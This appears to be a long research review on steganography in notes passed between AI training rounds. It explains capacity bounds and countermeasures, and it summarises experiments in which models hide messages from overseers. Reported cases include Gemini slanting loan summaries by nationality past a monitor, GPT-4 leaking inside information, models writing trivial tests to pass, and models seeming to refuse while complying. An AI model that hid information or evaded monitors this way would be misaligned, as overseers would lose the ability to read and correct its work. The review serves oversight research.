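An active warden alters messages as well as reading them. According to Anderson, such a warden can close a hidden channel completely if the warden understands the messages at least as well as the prisoners do and the hidden part separates cleanly from the rest. Otherwise the warden may only be able to reduce the flow of hidden information. If a prisoner can change 2 per cent of a picture without spoiling it, so can the warden, but a key can stop the warden from finding out which 2 per cent holds the hidden message.

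Hopper, von Ahn and Langford set an upper limit on how much hidden information can survive when a warden may replace a text only with certain acceptable substitutes. If δ is the largest share of innocent texts that any one substitute could stand in for, a general-purpose method can reliably send at most log₂(1/δ) bits per text.

For notes, an acceptable substitute would be any text with the same visible meaning, so δ is the share of notes with the most common meaning. If one note in 32 has that meaning, up to 5 bits can get past even a perfect paraphraser. Those bits would all be in the choice of what to report, since the paraphraser has replaced the wording. The Alignment Research Center's objection about claims that nobody can check also concerns this information that paraphrasing doesn't remove.

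### Staying close to a reference

Imitation can limit the payload without anyone having to find the code. Suppose W(n | s) is the probability that the writer produces note n when the secret is s, and W(n) is its overall probability of producing n. Let Q(n) be a reference distribution that does not depend on the secret, such as the notes of people who never saw it. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, give the derivation:

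I(S; N) = average of log₂ [W(n | s) / W(n)]

= average of log₂ [W(n | s) / Q(n)] − D(W(n) ‖ Q(n))

≤ average over s of D(W(n | s) ‖ Q(n)).

The second line multiplies and divides by Q(n). The subtracted term is a relative entropy, which is never negative, so dropping it can't make the total smaller. If the writer's notes stay within 5 bits of the reference on average, the payload can't exceed 5 bits. This result has long been in textbooks, and *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (2023) lists it as the "golden formula".

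The "failed" and "broke" openings show that the tightness of the bound depends on the reference. A writer that chooses between them according to the answer conveys 1 bit whatever the reference is. If the reference uses both openings equally often, the writer's divergence from it is also 1 bit. If the reference almost always uses "failed", the divergence is 3.3 bits. The 2.3-bit difference is the term that the last step drops.

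Small divergences add up over a long note. A writer that diverges from the reference by only 0.05 bits per token could hide up to 20 bits in 400 tokens. To guarantee that a note of that length hides no more than 5 bits, the divergence would have to stay within 0.0125 bits per token.

### When the bound fails

The bound fails if the people the model imitates also saw the secret, because its derivation assumes that the reference does not depend on the secret. Suppose people who know the answer write "failed" for yes and "broke" for no 90 per cent of the time. A model that imitates them perfectly has zero divergence from them, yet each of its notes conveys 0.53 bits about the answer.

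This is a serious limitation for amplification, where the person works with a model that may have seen everything the writer will see. It also affects the penalty in Ray's loop, which compares the writer with the original model given the same input, including the secret. If the secret already influenced the original model's wording, the penalty does not remove that influence.

As one remedy, developers could list the facts that belong in the note, have a separate model, given only those facts, put them into words, and measure how far the writer's wording strays from that model's. The same derivation then gives a limit on how much the wording adds to the visible facts, but not on what the writer signals through its choice of facts.

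A low imitation error is also weaker evidence against hidden messages than the bound might suggest, because relative entropy depends on the order of the two distributions. The bound uses D(writer ‖ reference), as does the penalty in Ray's loop. Ordinary imitation training reduces D(people ‖ writer), which is the order in Cachin's definition. The order matters if a model hides a lot on rare occasions. Suppose it copies people exactly in 99 notes out of 100, and in the other one hides 200 bits in a code that the reader recognises. Its imitation error rises by at most 0.015 bits per note, which would be very hard to notice, but its average payload is about 2 bits. Over 50 rounds there is a 60 per cent chance that it never uses the code, so even an auditor who could recognise the code would often find nothing.

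### One note at a time, or a notebook

Suppose each note replaces the last, and the reader gets nothing else from earlier rounds. A secret that the writer saw in round 1 must then pass through nine notes to reach round 10. No step can add information about the secret, so the note with the smallest payload limits how much of it can get through. If a paraphraser leaves 5 hidden bits in each note, no round can start with more than 5 hidden bits from the past, however long the chain has run.

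Copying also introduces errors. If a one-bit signal flips in 1 per cent of handovers, it will be correct after 50 handovers only 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A writer with 5 bits to spare could repeat the signal five times, and the reader could take the majority value. If the errors were independent, the error rate per handover would fall to about 1 in 100,000. A limit on the length of each note is therefore better at stopping a long hidden message than a short one that models keep renewing.

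In an accumulating notebook, each round adds a note and later readers see them all, so the limits add up. If paraphrasing limits each note to 5 hidden bits, 40 notes can hide 200 bits, as many as a single unparaphrased note. Fifty notes can hide 250 bits, compared with 10,000 without paraphrasing. Replacing the note each round is safer in this respect, but readers lose the record of earlier work.

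A rule that each note replaces the last has this effect only if the note is the only route between rounds. Files, code comments and databases can also carry information forward, as the shared code editor did in Ought's relay. So can the next model's weights, if developers train it on old notes. Even with no other route, up to 5 hidden bits can pass at every handover. Each reader may act on the bits it receives before passing on different ones, so the effects on the finished work can accumulate even though the stored payload does not.

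### What a length limit does

A length limit reduces a note's hidden capacity in proportion. Assuming half a bit per token, shortening the note from 300 words to 100 reduces its capacity from 200 bits to about 67, and the capacity left after paraphrasing falls from about 5 bits to less than 2. Wu and colleagues' cap of 128 to 384 tokens on book summaries would allow 64 to 192 bits.

A length limit cannot rule out a one-bit signal, because any useful note is long enough to carry one. At half a bit per token, two tokens are enough. One bit can matter a great deal if the writer and the reader already associate it with a whole course of action, such as favouring one supplier in every plan. The models' weights already contain the description of that action, so the note only has to select it. Five bits can select among 32 such actions. The size of a payload is therefore a poor guide to how much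 harm it could do.

A maximum length also leaves the writer free to choose the exact length. If a note can be 1 to 400 tokens long, the choice among 400 lengths could in principle convey 8.6 bits. Requiring a fixed number of tokens would remove this option but encourage padding.

Shorter notes also lose useful content, as the errors in Wu and colleagues' summaries showed. How much they lose depends on what is cut. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares written reasoning that follows the same plan at different lengths. In models with their own reasoning training, the extra length made almost no difference to accuracy. Restating and elaborating never distinguished successful attempts from failed ones, but checking a result did in several models. A length limit may therefore do little harm if it removes repetition, but more if it removes checks. However, these tests concern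 a model working from its own reasoning, and a reader new to the task may need explanations that the writer does not.

Short text may also be easier to oversee. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) cites earlier research which found that verbose reasoning makes weak models worse overseers and puts more strain on human readers. The paper proposes to test legibility partly by having a weaker model continue from a stronger one's unfinished reasoning, which is similar to one round continuing from another's note.

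### Do length penalties make text harder to monitor?

Developers can enforce a limit by cutting off notes that run too long, or train a model to be brief by reducing its reward for every extra token. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) calls such penalties a main way to make reasoning more efficient. In a simple version, a correct answer earns 1 minus a small amount per token, and a wrong answer earns nothing. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that combining rewards for correctness and brevity in this simple way often makes models perform worse.

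A fixed length limit and a length penalty may affect hidden content differently. A writer with space left under a fixed limit gains nothing by saving another word, but under a penalty every word saved raises its reward, so it always has an incentive to give words a second meaning. Roger and Greenblatt list penalties on long text as one reason a model might learn to encode its reasoning.

Evidence is mixed on whether penalties make reasoning less open. Little (2026), in *Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable*, trained two Qwen3 models (4 billion and 14 billion parameters) to reason more briefly. Both used far fewer tokens and kept most of their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Hints placed in the questions influenced their answers about as much as before, but a monitor reading the reasoning was less able to detect that influence.

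*Side effects of length penalty in RL* found the opposite in the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The researchers trained both on mathematics with a length penalty, then gave them 5,000 multiple-choice questions with hints. Among cases where a hint had changed the answer, they counted the reasoning as honest only if it said the answer depended on the hint. The share of honest reasoning rose as the penalty grew stronger. In the most heavily penalised model, about 59 per cent of the rise remained after adjusting for length, so shorter answers alone did not account for it. The researchers couldn't explain the effect.

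Measured honesty seems to depend heavily on how it is scored. An earlier study reported that length penalties reduced honesty, but it scored honesty by searching for words from the hint, such as "professor". A model can mention the professor and then claim to have ignored the advice. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* rescored that study's models by its own standard, and the decline became a rise. Moving the hint elsewhere in the question also changed the results considerably.

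Separate evidence favours longer reasoning. Aigazine's *Longer AI reasoning chains prove easier to monitor*, a secondhand summary of OpenAI research, reports that monitors did better as reasoning grew longer in four OpenAI models. The research paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, warns that the ability to monitor reasoning may be fragile under different training procedures. The finding is also only indirect evidence about length penalties, because it doesn't show what happens when training pushes a model to be brief.

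None of these results shows models inventing a private shorthand. Little describes influences that go unmentioned, which is different from text that people can't read. In *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, output fell to about 15 per cent of its original length without obviously breaking down, though the researchers could not compress it further. They also saw more shortcuts. On a spelling check, accuracy fell from 94 to 84 per cent, partly because the model sometimes judged whole paragraphs instead of each word. On some programming tasks, the model left out code it should have copied, with no sign of the decision in its reasoning.

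These results apply only partly to notes. A model that fails to mention a hint still has the hint in its input, whereas the next round receives only the note. If the writer leaves the hint out, the next round won't have it, but a conclusion that depended on it may remain. For example, a note that recommends a supplier without giving the real reason would still pass on the hint's influence through the visible recommendation. These are also single-model experiments on fairly small models, and they do not test whether omissions build up over many rounds. Developers who add a length penalty would therefore need to check its effect on their own notes.

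### Fixed forms and restricted vocabularies

A more direct approach is to reduce the number of ways to say the same thing. A form with ten fields and four options in each can hold at most 20 bits, including everything it openly reports. If a writer can list ten findings in any order, the order alone could convey almost 22 bits, but software can remove these by sorting the list into a fixed order.

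A small vocabulary is less effective on its own, because a writer could still arrange the permitted words in many equivalent ways. Anderson groups texts that have the same meaning and says an ideal compression program would keep only one from each group. A form for notes would likewise have to allow only one wording for each meaning to leave the writer no choice of wording. Even then, the writer could choose what to include. Anderson's example is a mapmaker, who must decide which bends of a coastline to show when drawing a smaller map from a larger one.

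A vocabulary limit also leaves the writer free to choose the order of reasoning steps. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) hid information in patterns of high-level reasoning behaviour instead of in particular words. In four model families, the hidden information survived a strong paraphraser better than keyword-based codes did, without making the reasoning less useful. A form would therefore need to fix the sequence of steps as well as the words.

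Roger and Greenblatt suggest similar rules for content that is hard to paraphrase. An evaluator could penalise a writer that doesn't use the standard example of an idea, or enforce coding standards that leave fewer choices. They did not test these rules and were unsure how well standardisation would work for material such as code or scientific papers.

Forms also work badly when something unexpected happens, which is often when the next round most needs a good explanation. A free-text box solves this but brings back the hidden capacity, about 67 bits for 100 words under the half-bit assumption. A reasonable compromise would be to put routine results in fixed fields, keep the box short, and have a paraphraser rewrite only its text.

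## Experiments that ask models to hide a message

Even if a note has room for a hidden message, a model may not be able to put one there. The most direct test is to tell a model to hide a message, or reward it for doing so, and see whether another model can recover it. A model that succeeds is able to hide messages, but it may never do so in ordinary work.

The results can also understate what training could produce. A model that hides a message on request has to devise a code and apply it without mistakes, and the reader has to come up with the same code. None of this is necessary in Ray's argument, because training can build up matching habits of wording that neither model could describe. A failure under instruction is therefore weak evidence that trained models would fail too.

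Some researchers count an attempt as successful if the reader recovers the message, while others also require that an overseer fails to notice it.

### Early tests with ordinary text

In 2024, Motwani and colleagues tested six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-4 got a hidden message past an overseer model to its intended reader about 26 per cent of the time. Tests of separate skills suggest that it usually failed because models often didn't settle on the same code and made mistakes in applying codes. GPT-4 and a copy of itself settled on the same simple code about 56 per cent of the time, but on the same complex code only about 16 per cent. GPT-4 handled Base64, a common format for writing data as text, correctly 92 per cent of the time, but a basic letter-shifting cipher only 54 per cent.

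One of their case studies comes closer to testing whether a model is inclined to hide messages. GPT-4 gave investment advice while an overseer read its answers, and its instructions forbade it to share the inside information it had. It refused at first, but disclosed the information after the user supplied background knowledge that could serve as a code and that the overseer seemed to lack. The user had provided the code, so GPT-4 did not start the concealment itself, but it became willing to share the information once the exchange appeared secret.

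A year later, the best models could hide longer messages. *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (Karpov et al., 2025) reports that proprietary models hid 24-bit payloads on request with up to 65 per cent accuracy, mostly without detection. By the formula Roger and Greenblatt use, 65 per cent accuracy at 24 bits is about 15 bits per text. OpenAI's o1 generally did better than the other models.

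The same researchers also trained open-weight models to hide messages, which reached up to 60 per cent accuracy on 4-bit messages, or about 1.4 bits per text by the same formula. In the training experiment on the project page of *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models*, Llama 3.1 8B learned to hide messages while summarising text. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the summaries and looked for hidden messages. It was an old model by then, so evading it is only weak evidence that a model could evade a strong overseer. Still, the experiment shows that direct reward can teach even a small model to hide something in a summary.

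Ding, Engels and Yang, in *Scales of AI Covert Communication*, also had a model hide messages in a summary, this time of *Moby Dick*. One copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash proposed a hiding strategy, a second wrote the summary, a third tried to recover the message, a fourth looked for anything suspicious and a fifth graded the result. The first copy then used the scores to propose a better strategy. The models succeeded 91 per cent of the time with a 1-bit message, and the rate fell steadily as the message grew longer.

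The 91 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because guessing one bit succeeds half the time. The models also had two advantages that models in two rounds of iterated training would not normally have. A third model gave the writer and the reader the strategy, so they didn't have to find it independently. A suspicious summary also lost only 1 point on a task worth up to 10, so the models had little reason to be careful.

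If 9 per cent of handovers flipped the bit, it would be correct only about 57 per cent of the time after ten rounds. Ding and colleagues suggest that models could send longer messages by using a 1-bit method repeatedly.

### Did the writer fail, or the reader?

A low success rate can be misleading if the writer hid the message correctly and the reader missed it. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, separated failures to hide a message from failures to read it. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash short private messages to hide in answers to everyday requests. The models had to follow one of six encoding rules, and each then tried to read its own texts with the same rule. Software given the original message checked whether it could reconstruct that message from the text. No overseer looked for suspicious wording.

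Among 7,200 texts, Tailor and colleagues found 168 in which the message could be recovered but the reader missed it. They also found 706 in which the message appeared in patterns that the instructions did not specify, such as the lengths of words. Gemini wrote 675 of these, more than a quarter of its texts. The software found the patterns only after the researchers had examined the texts and added new checks. An auditor who searches notes for a fixed list of codes could easily miss such patterns, even if they know the general rule.

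The models also differed in how well they could follow a writing rule. When the first letters of successive sentences had to spell out the message, Gemini placed every letter correctly in 374 of 400 texts and GPT-5.4-mini in 210. In a harder version that used every other sentence, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell to 17, mostly because its answers had too few sentences. A length limit would therefore have blocked many of these messages.

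Recovering a message does not prove that the reader decoded all of it. Tailor and colleagues changed one hidden letter in each of 58 texts, for instance turning "me" into "ne". Gemini returned the original message in 44 cases and the altered one in four. When they replaced the whole message, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. It was evidently reading the text, but it seems to have corrected unlikely words to more likely ones.

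Such guessing means that a message made of ordinary words contains less information than its length suggests. It might also help the message survive many rounds, since each reader could repair small copying errors before writing the next note, which would not be possible with a random string.

### Shared parameters as a private channel

In iterated training, the writer and reader often have almost the same parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so both might generate the same secret key by default. They would not need to agree on a key first, so an overseer would have no agreement to see.

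Researchers first gave models a list of numbers to use as a key and asked them to encode a short message by any method. OpenAI's o3-mini encoded messages best, but models from DeepSeek and Google that had the key decoded its messages as well as o3-mini did. Sharing the encoder's parameters therefore gave no further advantage.

The result changed when the models had to come up with the key themselves, which was the Latin name of a bird. GPT-4.1 could still read about half of the messages it had correctly encoded, while other models did worse. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on phrases that mentioned a single species. The fine-tuned model became more likely to choose that species as its key, and no other model could read its messages.

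This is perhaps the most relevant result for iterated training, because each new model usually shares much of its training data with the one before. A harmless quirk in that data could serve as a key that appears nowhere in the notes. These messages were openly in code, so the experiment tested who could read them, not whether they looked innocent. In a separate test, o3-mini had to hide a message in harmless text while another model looked for anything suspicious. It often made simple encoding mistakes, or ignored the key, so that having the key gave a reader no advantage. The researchers expected access to software tools to prevent many of the encoding mistakes.

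Ding and colleagues tested how fast two models that share a key can settle on a code without discussing how to use the key. One model, the writer, had to send the other, the reader, a number from 1 to 32. After each attempt, both were told only whether the reader had recovered the number. Two copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 40 per cent of the time at first, or 55 per cent if the writer could use Python, and reached 95 per cent after 20 attempts. Without Python, pairs that combined Gemini with Llama 3.3 70B did worse than either model paired with itself.

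The feedback in this test resembles outcome reward because it depends only on whether the reader succeeded. But the models were trying to agree on a code and could look back at all their earlier attempts. A model trained in rounds has no such record unless someone puts it in the notes.

Ding and colleagues also tried to train very small neural networks to invent a code from scratch, using a shared key. The networks failed, often because the one writing the messages learned to send the same symbol every time. But when the researchers fixed the correct rule in one network, the other learned to match it. This difference may matter for iterated training, where an earlier model's habits are already fixed when developers train its successor. The successor would only have to learn an existing code. The comparison is only suggestive, because the networks were far simpler than language models and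 the researchers rewarded them directly for secrecy.

Tailor and colleagues gave all three of their models the same 158 texts, which hid messages in the lengths of words. Gemini, which had written 153 of the texts, recovered 157 messages, while GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. Gemini may have recognised its own habits or may be better at such puzzles, so it is hard to separate the effect of similarity between writer and reader from the effect of skill.

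A further test suggests that the other models mainly struggled to find the pattern. On 72 of Gemini's texts that used various patterns, Claude recovered five messages with the original instructions and 57 once the researchers explained how to extract the hidden symbols. GPT-5.4-mini improved from 16 to 30. A trusted model may therefore find nothing in a note because it hasn't been told how the message is hidden, even if it could decode the message with that explanation.

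### Messages hidden in images

The strongest recent result uses images instead of text. In October 2026, Bryan Chan and three colleagues in the Singapore AI Safety Fellowship asked Claude Fable 5.1 to hide 50 short messages, in 15 languages, in ordinary-looking pictures, without telling it how. According to Clubic's *Une IA d’Anthropic cache un message dans les étoiles*, a fresh session of the same model then recovered 39 of the messages from screenshots alone. GPT-6 Astra, from a different company, recovered 44. When the models switched roles, Fable recovered 42 of Astra's 50 messages.

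The models had no agreed code, yet they recovered most of each other's messages. Fable usually represented letters by the heights of objects, such as stars or buildings. Given the same instructions, Astra never used height and often chose Morse code. The models did not need to choose the same method, because the reader measured the picture and worked out a rule that made sense of it. Heute, an Austrian newspaper, reported that neither model invented a completely new kind of code.

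Astra's lead over the fresh copy of Fable was only five pictures out of 50, which could easily be chance, but the results give no sign that a copy reads its own model's messages better than an outsider does. This counts against Hoagy Cunningham's proposal to exchange readers between separately trained models, because a capable outsider may understand a code it has never seen. It is also encouraging for auditing, since a trusted model from another developer could find the same messages if asked to look.

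The results seem to depend heavily on what the models are asked to do. The researchers told the models reading the pictures that a picture might contain a message, but that they should assume nothing. Clubic reports that one internet user had to ask very leading questions before Fable and Astra noticed the message in a picture of a starry sky. The researchers themselves had trouble spotting the messages. Arab 48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يبتكر طرقًا لإخفاء المعلومات داخل الصور دون اتفاق مسبق* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that the experiment does not show that models start secret exchanges by themselves, because the models were explicitly told to hide messages or look for them.

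These rates can't be assumed to apply to written notes, because a short progress report has fewer details that don't matter than a picture, where viewers accept many positions, angles and colours as decoration. The screenshot also worked somewhat like a paraphraser, since it destroyed most messages hidden in colour but generally preserved those hidden in height. The experiment is most relevant to schemes whose notes may include charts or diagrams. Allowing only plain text would prevent messages from being hidden in images this way.

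### Control over written reasoning

A model can hide information in its wording only if it can control that wording. CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks from OpenAI and several universities, tests how well models control their written reasoning. In a typical task, the model must solve a problem without using a certain word in its reasoning, or while reasoning in a particular style. The score is the share of attempts in which the model followed the instruction.

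Shivam, in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, reports the results from March 2026, in which thirteen models scored between about 0.1 and 15.4 per cent. DeepSeek R1 scored lowest, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the higher scorers. Some models acknowledged that they had to avoid a word, then kept using it. Larger models tended to have slightly more control, and telling a model that it was being evaluated could raise its score modestly.

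The newest model in that comparison was GPT-5.2, so the scores are a poor guide to the much stronger models released since. Later research has looked into why control is so low. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compares twelve models on tasks such as avoiding the first person or numbering every sentence. These tasks are much easier than hiding a message that a reader can recover.

Low scores are reassuring for people who monitor reasoning, but less so for people who read notes. A note is finished text that the model writes for someone else, and models seem to control finished text much better. In the sentence test, Gemini 3.5 Flash got 374 of 400 texts right, a far higher rate than any that Shivam reports, although the tasks and models differ. If a scheme passes the reasoning itself to the next round, the CoT-Control results apply more directly.

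### Passing a message and thinking in code

Hiding a finished message is also different from encoded reasoning, because the writer can work out the answer first and encode it afterwards.

*investigating encoded reasoning in llms* describes a test of whether models allowed to write only certain kinds of text would encode their reasoning in that text and use it to solve problems. The researchers found little evidence of this beyond a few hand-picked examples. Their best guess is that following the restriction competes with solving the problem, and that this competition grows as the restriction takes a model further from familiar text. They note that this agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that models have trouble reasoning in ciphers.

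*NEST* (2026) examines whether models can follow instructions to hide their reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. In fewer than 1 per cent of cases, GPT-5.2 appeared to refuse but followed the instruction. An auditor therefore can't take a refusal in a note as proof that the note contains nothing hidden.

Earlier work by the lead researcher gives a reason to test message passing first. *NEST* recounts that GPT-4o failed to send a secret by hiding bits in its choice among likely words. The researcher guessed that a model that can't pass hidden messages can't reason in hidden form either, though this was far from certain. The results of Schulz and colleagues show that a model that can pass hidden messages may still be unable to reason in hidden form.

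Iterated training might make this limitation less important. Suppose a model in one round hides an intermediate result in its note. The model in the next round recovers it, takes the problem one step further and hides the new result. Each model does only a little encoded reasoning, but the notes together contain a longer chain of it. Each step would require the next model to recover the hidden result correctly, so at the error rates in these experiments, mistakes would soon accumulate.

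Each reader would also have to decode the hidden result, and an overseer may notice the decoding more easily than the message itself. In the image experiment, the reader wrote Python code to measure the pictures, and Chan and colleagues said the decoding was obvious to anyone monitoring the model's tool use. An overseer would lose this advantage if the reader could decode the message without writing anything down.

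## Experiments where training rewarded hiding without asking for it

Some experiments test whether rewards alone lead to hidden content, without any instruction to hide it. An early one involved images instead of text.

### A photograph hidden in a map

CycleGAN is a system that learns to translate between two kinds of image. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and a second network, G, turns maps into photographs. Training rewards F for maps that look real. It also penalises the two networks for any difference between the original photograph and the one that G rebuilds from the map:

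‖G(F(x)) − x‖.

A matching term covers maps turned into photographs and back. F was meant to record the photograph's contents in visible features of the map.

A map leaves out details such as trees and roof colours, so the same map fits many different photographs. Yet the rebuilt photographs were nearly identical to the originals. In one case, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although that part of the map looked solid grey. When Chu and colleagues increased the map's contrast, they found extra variation that had been too fine and faint to see.

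The hidden signal was fragile. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 damaged the rebuilt photograph almost as badly as far stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards some detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth changes to the map did little harm, so the signal was mostly separate from the map that people see.

G, the network that reads the maps, also adapted to the network that writes them. As training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make G produce a chosen photograph. A network trained to read notes for their usefulness might likewise become more sensitive to small differences in wording.

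The two demands on F resemble those on a note that must look normal and help the next round. But training gave F much more guidance than a language model usually gets. The training algorithm could trace the error in the final photograph back through G to calculate how to adjust the map. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the scores its attempts receive, usually gives a language model only a score for the text it wrote. The CycleGAN result shows that rewarding recovery can produce hiding, but hiding would probably develop more slowly in text.

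Chu and colleagues suggested adding a fourth channel to the map image, where F could store the missing details without disguising them. The equivalent for notes would be a separate field for details that the main summary leaves out. This would help only if the overseer is willing to let the next round have those details.

### The loan experiment

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found a similar effect in text. They gave the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash a task with two steps. The model first reads a loan application and summarises the factors that matter. It then sees only its summary and decides whether to accept or reject the application. The summary is a note that the model passes to itself between two rounds.

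They generated the applications with software, so that nationality would be more useful than anything else in them:

1. An applicant whose income exceeds their expenses gets the label "accept", and everyone else gets "reject".
2. The software reverses a random 30 per cent of the labels.
3. It makes every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labelled "reject" English.

A decision that matches the label earns 1 point, and any other decision loses 1 point. Income and expenses predict the label 70 per cent of the time, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, while one that uses it can average 1. For a reader who already knows the income and expenses, nationality adds only about 0.88 bits of information.

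A second copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, not updated during training, monitored the summaries. It rated how far each one discussed or hinted at nationality, and the writer lost up to 1 point based on that rating. The summary instructions didn't mention nationality or include any request to hide anything.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the decision also shapes the summary. In five training runs, the model's decisions scored above the 0.4 limit, while the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002. Farquhar and colleagues then changed only the nationality in each application, keeping the correct label the same. The model's score fell sharply, which shows that nationality was influencing its decisions.

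The model passed on applicants' nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant, a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, wanted to borrow $5,000. The model described the loan as small relative to her income when the application said she was Welsh, but stressed how little she had left to spend when it said she was English. In other cases, the model made a fairly good application look weak by pointing out missing information, such as a credit history. In the talk *Optimization around Control*, Farquhar said the difference was hard to detect without comparing two summaries side by side.

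### Was it a private code?

*NEST* calls this behaviour dog-whistling instead of steganography, because anyone can read the text and its slant depends on the reader. The objection is partly about terminology, but it also affects an overseer's options. If any reader would respond to the slant, a trusted model might reveal it by making the same decisions.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether the summaries worked only for a trained reader by giving them to an untrained copy of Gemini. Early in training, the untrained copy scored close to the trained model, but eventually it scored only about half as much. They conclude that the model first exploited the way Gemini already read summaries, then developed a strategy that relied on its own training as a reader.

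The final gap alone doesn't prove a private code. The model trained with MONA wrote neutral summaries and had a similar advantage over an untrained reader, because it had learned to make better decisions from ordinary facts. The change in the gap under ordinary training is better evidence, since the summaries became less useful to the untrained copy over time. For auditors, this would mean that a trusted model that detects the slant in early rounds may become less reliable later.

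### The penalty made little difference

In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model gained points for mentioning nationality. It still conveyed nationality through tone instead of mentioning it. They think this happened because Gemini already tended not to mention nationality. If so, the model would rarely have stated it openly during training, and there would have been few chances to reward it for doing so.

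This complicates the argument that models hide information mainly because stating it openly lowers their reward. A habit from earlier training can have the same effect as a penalty, so removing a penalty from an iterated scheme may not be enough to get models to state that information openly.

### Rewarding each step separately

MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, and it is a form of step approval. Let s be the situation at a step, a the model's action and r the reward. At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that maximise

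r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + average of [γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …].

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops all the later rewards and maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Training is short-sighted, but the overseer can still reward actions that prepare for the future.

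In the loan task, let m be the monitor's penalty and d the reward for the decision. Ordinary training rewards the summary with −m + γd, while MONA rewards it with −m alone. Both methods reward the decision with d. They therefore use the same information, and MONA doesn't require anyone to notice the slant.

The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, roughly the best possible without using nationality. Its penalties were as low as under ordinary training, and changing an applicant's nationality had little effect on its score. The decision step learned to use income and expenses well, but it had no hidden signal to use because training had not rewarded the summary step for providing one.

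The protection disappeared in another version of the experiment, where Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a fixed copy of Gemini and used the result of that copy's decision as the approval score. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, which supports the earlier concern about grading a note by how well another model performs using it.

Farquhar and colleagues warn that more sophisticated predictors can cause the same problem. For example, if an overseer asked a prediction market how well a summary will work, traders who noticed the hidden nationality would bet on a high score without telling the overseer why. For most purposes, Farquhar and colleagues recommend that overseers predict how useful a step will be without seeing what the model does afterwards.

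### What MONA costs and what it can't fix

MONA somewhat reduces measured performance. In the loan task this was intended, because the extra points came from using nationality. In a second experiment, Gemini wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training it learned to write the same trivial test ten times, followed by code that returned a fixed answer. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on tests it had not written.

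Where the reward measures success accurately, MONA can make a system perform worse. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant, so training that relied on their approval would probably never have produced it. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought posed limited risks.

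In principle, MONA could improve on imitation in schemes that rely on it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval score equals the average later reward when an expert finishes the task, the resulting model would do at least as well as the expert from every starting point. The model picks the best action at each step assuming the expert will take over afterwards, while a perfect imitator only matches the expert. A real overseer would have to estimate this score, so the guarantee would be weaker.

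MONA does not prevent a model from exploiting a flaw within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A model writing a note could mislead the overseer about the note's value, since the overseer's approval is still part of its reward. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough to evaluate accurately.

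Like any form of step approval, MONA removes only the incentive that comes from later rewards. A model may still pursue its own aim or stumble on a harmful strategy, so Farquhar and colleagues do not guarantee that it will avoid multi-step schemes.

### Summaries of cover letters

Mathew, Matthews and colleagues (2024) studied a similar handover in *Hidden in Plain Text*. One model summarises a job applicant's cover letter, and another makes a decision from the summary. The researchers used two training methods, one of which adjusts the models' weights through reinforcement learning. The other leaves the weights unchanged and adds feedback on earlier attempts to the model's input, so that it can change its approach.

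They found that poorly chosen rewards could lead to unintended hidden communication. Neither monitoring the summaries nor paraphrasing them fully prevented it. This is more worrying than models hiding messages when instructed to, but the training was somewhat unusual. Farquhar and colleagues describe it as a non-standard mix of reinforcement learning and training on examples, and consider their own loan experiment the first to produce steganography with standard reinforcement learning.

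In *Some negative steganography results*, a post updated after the cover-letter study appeared, Roger (2023) wrote that the learned codes seemed very easy for people to understand. Roger suggested that the study succeeded partly because its hidden content was more naturally connected to the visible text than in Roger's own experiments. Better training may also have helped.

### Penalties on words in written reasoning

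A model that reasons in writing also reads its own earlier text, so penalising that text is another way to test whether training leads to substitution. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers and penalised certain strings in their reasoning, but never suggested using a code.

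In one task, Qwen-2.5-3B, a small 3-billion-parameter model, had to multiply two numbers. When training penalised the asterisk, the model wrote "times". When a short list of alternatives was also penalised, it used a typesetting command for the multiplication sign. After the list grew to about 70 entries, it used a character that looks almost like an asterisk. These substitutes got past software that searched for exact strings, but a person would understand them at once.

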